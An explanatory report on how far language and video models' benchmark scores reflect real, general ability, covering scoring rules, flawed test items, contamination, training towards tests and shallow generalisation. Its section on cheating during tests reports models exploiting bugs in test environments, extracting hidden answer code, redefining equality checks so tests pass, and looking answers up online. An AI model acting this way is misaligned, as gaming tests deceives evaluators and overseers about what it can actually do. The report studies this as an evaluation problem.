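# Benchmark scores and real usefulness: how far the abilities of language and video models generalise

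## The step from benchmark scores to usefulness and forecasts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, research mathematics, software repairs or visual puzzles, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. AI companies publish benchmark scores with nearly every new model. Scores have risen fast, and many people take this as a sign that very capable AI is close. The scores are also among the main evidence for "short timelines", which are forecasts that AI will soon reach some stated level of capability.

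That reading may be correct, but it takes several steps, and a person can accept some of them and reject others. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. For example, if a model does well on a set of mathematics problems, they report that it has mathematical reasoning. Users want to know other things, such as whether the system can do their taxes or teach their children.

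### How a benchmark produces a number

Scoring rules vary widely. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methods page of the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes the rules the firm used in autumn 2026. Terminal-Bench 4.0 sets 66 tasks on a computer's command line, and a suite of tests passes or fails each result. FrontierCode 2.0 asks for changes to open-source software. Tests and a language model applying a rubric grade the changes, and one failed blocking check reduces the score for the whole task to zero. For short exam answers, a language model decides whether each matches the official answer. The firm averages nine such evaluations into a single index, in which knowledge work, coding, science and a general category each have a quarter of the weight.

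Scores also depend on the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% with a different harness.

### How developers train the models

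Training a language model begins with pre-training on a vast quantity of text, much of it from the internet. The model is given a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next fragment of a word). The training program then computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the word that actually follows. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program adjusts the model's billions of parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, then repeats the process.

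Kearns explains why training a model to predict text yields more than fluent prose. Internet text records the products of human thought, including political arguments and worked mathematics, so a model that predicts the text better also models those products better. Prediction error falls smoothly, along a power law, as parameters, data and computation increase in the right proportions. Developers have acted on this by scaling up training. The computation used to train language models grew tenfold about every five years before 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer design that nearly all of them now use, and tenfold every 1.2 years after that. In their original form, however, these scaling laws describe accuracy on text from the same distribution as the training text. They don't guarantee improvement on out-of-distribution tasks, meaning tasks unlike the training examples in some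 stated respect.

After pre-training, developers train the model by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem with a known answer, or at a piece of code with tests attached. The program marks each attempt, and training makes the steps in the successful ones more probable, so nobody has to write out a worked solution. Developers also reward answers that human raters or other models prefer, but automatic checking is cheap and leaves little room for dispute. It works best in mathematics and programming, where benchmarks are also easiest to build.

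A video generation model produces video from text, an image or earlier frames, and most current ones work by diffusion. In training, developers take a real clip x, usually compressed into a smaller array of numbers, and mix it with random noise ε to get a·x + b·ε, where a and b set the proportions of clip and noise. A network receives the noisy clip, the noise level and a caption, and learns to estimate the noise. To generate a video, the program starts from pure noise and subtracts part of the estimated noise at each of many steps until a clean clip remains. The network processes many frames together, so a ball in one frame tends to stay the same ball in the next. The basic training target contains no term for mass or gravity, so the model learns whatever it gets right about physics from how things look in the footage.

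### The record since 2025

FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems by the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later solved six of 48 problems, or 13%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, compared with less than 10% for an Anthropic model from early 2026. OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra.

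In June 2026 Epoch AI issued a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The scores of 75% and above come from that version. A model gets no credit for a right answer when the official answer is wrong, so the old scores may have been too low. If 42% of the old Tier 4 problems were impossible to get right, which is a harsh assumption, the launch score of 5% would become about 9% and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would become about 65%. The correction would then explain a good part of the late jump but hardly any of the overall climb.

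ARC-AGI-2 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the model must work out a transformation from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. At its release in March 2025, the best reasoning models scored in the low single digits. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records a score of 90.4% in July 2026 on unpublished tasks. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* now describes the first two versions of the test as measures of "passive fluid intelligence" and leads with their interactive successor.

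Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen more slowly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents difficult academic questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. Scale AI, which helped to build the exam, counts 24% of the questions as multiple choice. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, the best model scored 8.3% at launch in January 2025, and the record had reached 48.4% by 12 February 2026, compared with roughly 90% for human experts in their own fields. The exam's makers had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, so by this measure progress was slightly slower than they had guessed. The test has changed here too, as Artificial Analysis now lists the original exam among its legacy tests and uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions whose scores do not continue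 the old series.

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Companies then turn to other tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists launch graphs for nine benchmarks and indices, which do not include any of the three above.

The low starting scores on all such curves can partly reflect how the questions were chosen. Humanity's Last Exam tested candidate questions on the leading models of the day and dropped those the models could answer. Scores on a benchmark built this way start near zero however able the models are, and part of the later rise only reverses the effect of that selection. But this effect cannot explain a score of 98% on research mathematics.

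### Four premises

To get from this record to a forecast, one needs four premises:

1. The score measures the ability that the benchmark is named for.
2. That ability extends beyond the kind of task tested.
3. The extended ability yields useful work.
4. The trend in scores therefore dates the arrival of very capable AI.

Premise 1 concerns what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for the ability the test is meant to measure. One familiar threat to it is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains test items or close copies of them. A model that has seen the answers can score well on a mathematics test without being good at mathematics.

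Premise 2 matters because even a perfectly valid test may cover only a narrow range of tasks. Narrow generalisation means success on new cases of the kinds of task a model was trained on, with little success on other kinds. *Humanity's Last Exam*, in a passage reproduced by the University of Sydney (2026), says that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions but would not alone suggest a capacity for autonomous research or artificial general intelligence.

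In premise 3, usefulness means the value of a model's output to someone who needs the work done, after accounting for the effort of checking and repairing it. Suppose a job takes a person an hour, and a model does it correctly 80% of the time. If checking takes 20 minutes and every failure means doing the job by hand, the job takes 32 minutes on average and the model is worth using. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average rises to 62 minutes, which is longer than doing the job without the model, even though the success rate is the same. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is puzzled that models do well on tests but have had little economic impact. The time spent checking and redoing their work is one possible explanation.

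Premise 4, which is about timing, assumes that the trend will continue and that some point on the scale corresponds to "very capable". Percentages on a test that ends at 100 do not provide such a point. (Time horizons, which score models by the length of task they can complete, are an attempt at a better scale.) Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about a 41% chance of working. Very capable AI could arrive soon even if the argument fails.

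### Two systems with the same score

Suppose two systems each answer 98 of the same 100 test questions correctly. One is a lookup table that matches the text of each question against questions and answers somebody entered beforehand. The other learns new kinds of task from instructions and a little practice, as a good new employee would. Both systems are equally likely to score 98, so anyone who began at even odds about which one took the test should stay there until they see other evidence.

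Fresh questions are the obvious thing to try. On four-option multiple choice, a table can only guess at questions it lacks, and its chance of getting ten of those right in a row is one in 4^10, or about one in a million. FrontierMath offers something close to this check. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 in the old Tier 4, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems to which OpenAI had access and 55% of those it had never seen, as Epoch AI reports. A table of OpenAI's answers would have produced the opposite pattern. (The difference is not statistically significant, so it is no sign that the model does better on unseen problems either.)

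However, a table could still pass this check if it stored recipes instead of answers, one for each familiar type of problem, with blanks for the details. It would answer any number of new questions of those types but fail on a type it had no recipe for. Success on new questions of familiar types therefore supports premise 1 but is little evidence for or against premise 2.

To tell a recipe table from a system that can learn, the tester has to teach a kind of task that the recipes do not cover. The tester could invent a notation or a board game, explain the rules and set twenty practice problems. A learner should make fewer errors as it works through the problems, and what it picked up should help with a related game. The table stays at chance throughout. A sceptic can always imagine a bigger table that includes this game, but the size soon becomes unmanageable. For a question with ten details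 that can each take ten values, the table needs ten billion rows, one for each version, while the learner needs only the rule.

Actual models fall somewhere between these two, and testing them on small variations of a question gives some idea of where. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across the variants and across repeated tries. Ordinary unreliability would produce most of this drop, so it is weak evidence that the models work like the table. At 97% accuracy, the chance of four right answers in a row is about 89% if errors are random. A clearer sign of a specific weakness is that 73% of the wrong answers, across all 18 models,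 were in visual perception.

### Weak, narrow, or slowly adopted

People who doubt that AI lives up to its scores may mean any of three things, and they often shift between them. The first is that models are weak and fail even at the kinds of task they score well on. The second is that models are narrow, good at those kinds of task but poor at others. The third is that models are already useful but firms are slow to adopt them. Small economic effects are compatible with all three, so they do little to show which is right.

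By late 2026, "weak" is hard to defend as a general description of the best models. Results on the held-out mathematics problems count against it, and so does work outside any benchmark, if Anthropic's account is accurate. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the new models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it in a form that a computer can verify line by line.

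Whether the model's abilities are narrow is still an open question. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, tested this in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) by giving the model jobs from unrelated fields. It worked out how to turn a small keyboard into a game console without public instructions. When told to launch a business that would earn $20,000 in a year, it screened 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce a newsletter for equipment sales representatives. Mollick concludes that the model is "almost" general intelligence, though it still falls well behind people in important areas. These are one user's trials, and we won't know until next year whether the newsletter earns $20,000, but a system that could only answer exam questions would not have got that far.

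A model can also be strong and fairly broad but still disappoint its users, in which case only premise 3 fails. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as such a model, one that solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wants, and that has drawn mostly negative feedback.

If slow adoption is the main obstacle, people who already use the models in their own work should be getting value from them, even after the effort of checking and fixing the output. The economic effects should then grow as other firms catch up, even if the models don't improve. If the obstacle is that the models' abilities are narrow, waiting will not help until developers train on the missing kinds of task or find a method that makes abilities carry over. Under slow adoption, forecasts based on benchmark scores may be right about when models gain an ability, though the economic effects arrive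 years later. If abilities are narrow, such forecasts apply only to work that resembles the tests.

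## Why a score can exceed the ability it is named for

The first premise, that a score measures the ability in the benchmark's name, depends on the benchmark's construct validity. Psychologists developed this concept for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Someone who sells a personality questionnaire needs an argument that the answers reflect personality and not, for example, a wish to make a good impression.

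Human IQ tests given to language models show how hard it can be to argue that a score reflects the ability a test is named for. An IQ is a rank among people. Test makers give the questions to a large sample of people, set the average at 100 and count 15 points for each standard deviation above or below it. The score is informative about people because psychologists have found that it correlates with other things, such as school results and performance at work, but those studies didn't include language models. Vocabulary questions work on people partly because most people have met broadly similar amounts of language, so those who know more rare words tend to learn quickly from what they read. A model trained on much of the internet has been trained on many examples of most rare words, so its vocabulary mainly reflects the amount of text in its training data. Repeating a string of digits strains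 human memory, but a language model can copy the digits from its input.

A model that scores 130 on an IQ test has answered as many questions correctly as a person at about the 98th percentile. It may or may not learn a new job as fast as that person would, and the only way to find out is to study models learning new jobs.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often the makers of AI benchmarks argue that their benchmarks are valid. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, the latest from 2024. They kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". A language model then screened out off-topic articles, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or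 substantially changed an old one.

Nearly every article had a weakness. About 78% defined the ability they set out to test, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% relied entirely on constructed ones, such as fictional conversations with questions about what each speaker believes. In 12.3% of cases, all the items came from datasets that happened to be available. Such reuse can skew a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, questions from a mathematics contest that bans calculators contain numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them is a poor guide to how it handles awkward numbers.

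Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Omitting these estimates and tests matters most for small benchmarks. On a test of 43 problems, the size of FrontierMath's hardest tier, a model with a true success rate of 80% could easily score anywhere from 68% to 92% by luck.

These shares are approximate, because two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some that companies quote most often. And a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argued that it was.

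Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic word problems, as a worked example. They judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics questions. They are more doubtful about treating the score as a measure of "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

Even when the claim is modest, the score may be wrong. Some of the test's questions may be faulty, or the model may have seen them in training. Its developers may have trained it on similar tasks to raise its score. The model may also have broken the rules during the test.

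### Faulty items

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024, and scores on it soon became standard in model launches. Each task comes from a real report of a fault or missing feature in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and must change the code to pass two sets of tests it cannot see. One set checks that the reported problem is solved, and the other checks that the change breaks nothing else.

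In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which raised the question of whether the remaining failures were due to limits in the models or flaws in the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

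The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a detail the description never mentioned. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram-drawing tool take account of type hints in Python code, and the tests try to load a function called `get_annotation`. A programmer who solves the problem but gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. For example, one problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a fix for three.

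Faults of these two kinds lower scores. The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, so a model that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would score about 84%. The best models were already close to that. (The true ceiling could be lower still, since the other 362 problems were outside the audit.)

OpenAI had advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a new audit suggested that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Many of the faults again made good solutions fail, but some tests checked too little, so incomplete repairs could pass and raise scores. Human reviewers picked weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. A separate review by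 AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, put the share at 4.1%.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% of all tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests probably account for some of those passes. For the rest, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement, perhaps from the conventions of the surrounding code, or it may have seen the original fix.

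Mathematics problems written by experts can be just as unreliable. Epoch AI once knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the FrontierMath problems and used 10% as a conservative estimate. In May 2026 it announced on the *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The final figure was 42%, and a corrected version followed in June 2026. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. These changes affected 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4.

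The consultancy Digital Applied reports in *FrontierMath v2* (2026) that all models scored higher on the corrected set, while their ranking stayed broadly the same. The errors did little harm to comparisons between models, presumably because every model loses the same point when the official answer is wrong.

### Contamination

OpenAI's auditors found signs of contamination among the faulty problems of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these, a Django task, require a parameter called `edit_only`. The task description does not ask for it, so someone working only from the description would have had little reason to think of it. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a parameter of that name might have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2.

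Faulty items and contamination therefore make each other worse, because a model that remembers the official solution has an advantage on an item that nobody can solve fairly. Those 31 tasks are worth about six points on the benchmark, as much as the best score had gained in the previous six months, although nobody has shown that memory explains success on all of them. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

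Researchers with access to a model's training data can look for contamination directly, usually by searching for long runs of words or characters that also occur in the test. Outsiders rarely have the data, but they can question the model. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem in SWE-bench Verified over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three models reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number, and its answer included the exact line numbers of the repair. Such answers prove that a model saw particular items, but they don't show how many points it gained from them.

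Researchers can estimate how far a score exceeds the ability by writing a new test that matches the old one and comparing the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human writers produced 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The team matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K.

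The comparison would be misleading if the new problems were harder, so Zhang and colleagues checked. They showed people five problems, one of them new, and asked which was the odd one out. People chose correctly 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems or 4.07 old ones. Two language models that predate GSM8K each scored about the same on both sets.

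Some 2024 models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, and models more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to show larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation. But the leading models showed little or no drop, and even Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems. Contamination had inflated some scores but was not their main source.

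These models are now outdated, and copies can be harder to spot than GSM1k's design assumes. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for "semantic duplicates", training examples that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They used Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data, and searched all of its post-training data and a 1% sample of the rest. A program turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and picked out the closest matches to each test item. A language model then judged which matches were duplicates.

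Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did about 76% of the problems in a test drawn from the programming-contest site Codeforces. Developers filter their training data, but mostly by looking for shared text, and no filter that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

To measure how much such duplicates raise scores, they trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, then tested it on both halves. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on each half. Training on similar texts that were not duplicates made hardly any difference. When duplicates made up 4 in every 10,000 training examples, a more realistic proportion, Olmo 3 and two Alibaba models, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, still gained 10 to 11 points on items that had no duplicate in the training data.

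This is a problem for anyone who uses fresh questions to detect contamination. If training on duplicates of some test items helps just as much with other items of the same kind, scores will not drop on a new test built to match the old one, and the original score will appear uncontaminated.

Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, though "narrow" fits better, since the models did succeed on new cases of the kind they had trained on. The evidence for this limit is weaker than the rest. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the related test for MuSR, where guessing would give about 24%, so the test might have been too hard to show a modest improvement. The Olmo model was also small, with 7 billion parameters, and the gains varied a lot between benchmarks. On MBPP, reworded duplicates added 7 points on the unseen half and only 2 on the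 half they duplicated.

### Training towards the test

Developers can raise a score without using any of the test's items, by choosing training tasks because they resemble the test. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever suggested that this happens widely and might help explain why models that do well on hard tests can still fail in very simple ways. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug and the model introduces a second one. When the user points this out, the model apologises and brings back the first bug.

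Sutskever offered two explanations. One, which he called the more whimsical, is that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded, so they fail at basic things. The other is that developers take inspiration from the tests when they choose tasks for reinforcement learning, perhaps without intending to, because they want their model to look good at launch. Pre-training involves little such choice, since developers use all the text they can get. If the models also generalise poorly, they would score well and then disappoint people who use them for other work.

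Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and generate variations to train on.

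Much of this is conjecture, and some is hearsay. Sutskever said that "from what I hear" all the companies have teams that produce new training tasks. He thinks these teams borrow ideas from the tests, but he gave no example. He also has an interest in people believing that current methods fall short, because he leads Safe Superintelligence, which he described as a research company for an age in which scaling alone is no longer enough.

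The comparison of the students suggests that a high score after enormous preparation is weaker evidence of talent than the same score after a little. It does not show that the first student's other 9,900 hours did any harm, because anyone who does very well after 100 hours is unusually talented. Sutskever himself said that such people have "it". Similarly, psychologists have found that coaching for IQ tests raises people's scores on the parts they practise, but that those scores then predict their performance on other tasks less well.

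Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment shows that training on a benchmark's kind of problem can raise the score on unseen items without improving performance as much on other tasks. Commercial developers do not publish their training tasks, so we don't know whether they produce this effect deliberately or how large it is in their models.

Training towards a test is not necessarily bad. If a company trains a model on thousands of software faults because a benchmark consists of them, the model may well become better at repairing software. The score could then be a valid measure of that skill, but it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence of how well the model does work it was not trained for.

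### Cheating during the test

METR is a non-profit that tests AI models. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but could not get a reliable time horizon because the model cheated too often. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model's trial submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

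METR published three values, which differ only in how it treated the runs with cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The test has more than 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, in Shakeel Hashim's publication Transformer. METR fits a curve to the results, which shows the chance of success falling as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. Small changes in the results on the longest tasks can greatly change that length.

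Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of runs on one-hour tasks and in 45% of runs on 16-hour tasks. METR's type of curve assumes that the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1−p)), fall by the same amount each time the task length doubles. The time horizon, which is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, is then about 13 hours. Suppose the model also cheated in another 30% of the runs on 16-hour tasks. If those runs count as successes, the success rate at 16 hours is 75%, and the log-odds fall from 2.2 to only 1.1 over the four doublings between one hour and 16 hours. They reach zero, or a 50% chance of success, after four more doublings, so the time horizon becomes 256 hours. Counting 30% of the runs at one task length differently therefore makes the time horizon about twenty times as long and puts it far beyond the longest task tested, where there is no data.

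Leaving out the runs with cheating also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so hardly anything constrained the curve at that end. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

The usual rule is probably the most sensible of the three, but it may give too low a value, because a model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly without the loophole. Counting all the cheating as success gives too high a value. Cheating that METR failed to detect would inflate even the lowest figure. METR does not consider any of the values robust. It instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. METR had not run those other benchmarks itself.

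Other models cheat as well. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter, in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* (December 2025), describes an experiment in which Zhong and colleagues made cheating easy to recognise by giving models programming tests that could not be passed without it. One test required a function to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases, the highest rate of the models they tried. Some models redefined the equality sign in the tests so that every comparison came out true.

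A model with internet access can also look up the answers during a test. Reiter cites work by Han and colleagues in which some models' performance on question-answering benchmarks fell by 15% when they could no longer reach Hugging Face, a site that hosted some of the test data. Using questions newer than the model's training data does not prevent this if someone has put the answers online.

### Critics of benchmarks, and better tests

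Reiter thinks the problem comes from incentives as well as bad tests. Academics gain from reporting good results, and companies use benchmarks as marketing. In his view, neither group loses much when someone questions its claims, so he does not expect careful evaluation to become the norm. He would rather measure how models affect the people who use them.

In March 2025, the computer scientist Reiter argued in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters* that researchers test what is easy to test. Very few people, he wrote, use language models to solve mathematics problems or answer complex scientific questions, yet many of the standard benchmarks consist of these tasks. In his own field, AI for medical patients, models repeatedly write things that upset patients. He had tried to get support to build benchmarks for this problem and failed.

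Other critics argue more generally that a task that requires intelligence in a person, such as chess, may not require it in a machine. Test makers often assume that a problem that requires deep understanding from a mathematician also requires it from a model. To justify this, they would have to show that models with high scores also do well on other tasks that matter, and few have tried. On this view, we can learn little about a model's general competence even from a test with no errors and no leaks.

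Defenders of benchmarks can reply that many known faults come from building tests out of public material. If experts write new problems and keep them private, models cannot have memorised the answers and cannot find them online. FrontierMath works this way, and GPT-5.4 Pro did no worse on the problems OpenAI had never seen than on those it had seen. Testers can also use questions from contests held after a model's release. For work with no single right answer, they can pay professionals to set and mark the tasks, as OpenAI does in its GDPval benchmark.

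Newer evidence also weakens one of Reiter's points. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. This is the kind of outside evidence the critics ask for, since it comes from mathematicians' own work. It is not conclusive, because some of the rise may come from authors being more willing to admit that they use AI, and an acknowledgement does not show how much checking the output needed.

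The inflation that researchers have measured is also too small to explain the largest gains. The drop on GSM1k was at most 8%, and a realistic number of semantic duplicates added 10 to 11 points, while the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 57 points in eight months. Training towards the test could have contributed more than either of these effects, but nobody outside the companies can measure it.

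Private tests also have weaknesses. FrontierMath was new, unpublished and written by experts, yet 42% of its problems needed correction or removal. Keeping it private may have let errors go unnoticed for longer, because few outsiders could check the answers. Public tests get more scrutiny but leak into training data. AI may ease this trade-off, since models can now help find errors that would once have taken experts too long to find, as they did for both FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

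Private test questions are rarely completely private either. To test a model that runs only on a company's computers, the tester has to send the questions there. Zhang and colleagues thought companies were unlikely to train on the questions, but held some problems back in case they did. New tasks also don't stop a model from exploiting loopholes in the test environment.

Keeping questions secret or writing new ones helps least against training towards the test. A company that has never seen a FrontierMath problem can still train its model on huge numbers of hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, and probably does. The resulting score may fairly measure skill at that kind of problem.

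## Narrow and shallow generalisation in language models

Training towards a test can give a model real skill at one kind of problem. The second premise is the stronger claim that success on the test is a sign of ability on other tasks. This inference can fail in two ways, which people often confuse.

Narrow generalisation means that a model succeeds only on the kinds of task its developers trained it on. Shallow generalisation means that its success depends on surface features, such as wording, names or layout, and disappears when these change, even though the underlying problem stays the same.

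A chess engine is narrow but not shallow. It can't play draughts or write a letter, but it still finds strong moves in positions that have never occurred in any recorded game, because it uses the rules to search through the consequences of possible moves. It plays just as well if the colours are swapped and the board is turned around.

A program can also be shallow without being narrow. For example, a program could store millions of questions and answers about medicine, law and cooking, and respond to each new question with the answer to the stored question that shares the most words with it. It would cover many subjects, but an unusual phrasing could make it pick the wrong answer.

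A tester can detect shallow generalisation by changing only how a problem is presented, and narrow generalisation by changing the problem itself. A narrow model may still be very useful for its own kind of task, while a shallow model is unreliable even on that kind of task.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the software engineer François Chollet argued that skill at particular tasks is a poor measure of intelligence. Developers can buy skill at almost any task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, as they did for chess and Go, and the result tells us little about how the system would cope with anything else. Chollet instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. In simplified form, his measure is:

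intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows before it starts on a task, and experience is the data or practice it then gets. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test cases depart from that experience. If Sutskever's two programming students start with the same knowledge and reach the same level, the denominator is much smaller for the one who practised for 100 hours than for the one who practised for 10,000, so the first counts as more intelligent. Chollet expressed these quantities as the lengths of the shortest programs that would do certain jobs. No general method can calculate those lengths, so his formula is more useful for designing tests than for producing a number.

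Chollet also ranked systems by how far they generalise. The lowest level is no generalisation, as in a program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible game, so it never meets a new situation. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs. Broad generalisation covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations the designers did not foresee. A household robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would have it. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and Chollet's example is human beings. In this report, narrow generalisation means roughly his local level.

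He also required the situation to be new to the developers as well as to the system. This matters for benchmarks because developers who know what the test looks like can build part of the solution into the system.

Someone who needs a tax return checked doesn't care how much training the model had, so a system could be very useful without being very intelligent in Chollet's sense. Learning efficiency becomes important when nobody has prepared the model for the task.

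### Altering familiar problems

The best-known test for shallowness is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. A program filled in the blanks to produce 50 versions of each problem. The models' average accuracy was up to 9 percentage points lower on these versions than on the originals.

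Mirzadeh and colleagues also added sentences that sounded relevant but had no effect on the answer. In a problem about how many kiwis Oliver picks over three days, the added detail was that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. Some models subtracted these five from the total. These additions reduced accuracy by 65 points for the worst-affected model and by 17 for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were reproducing reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

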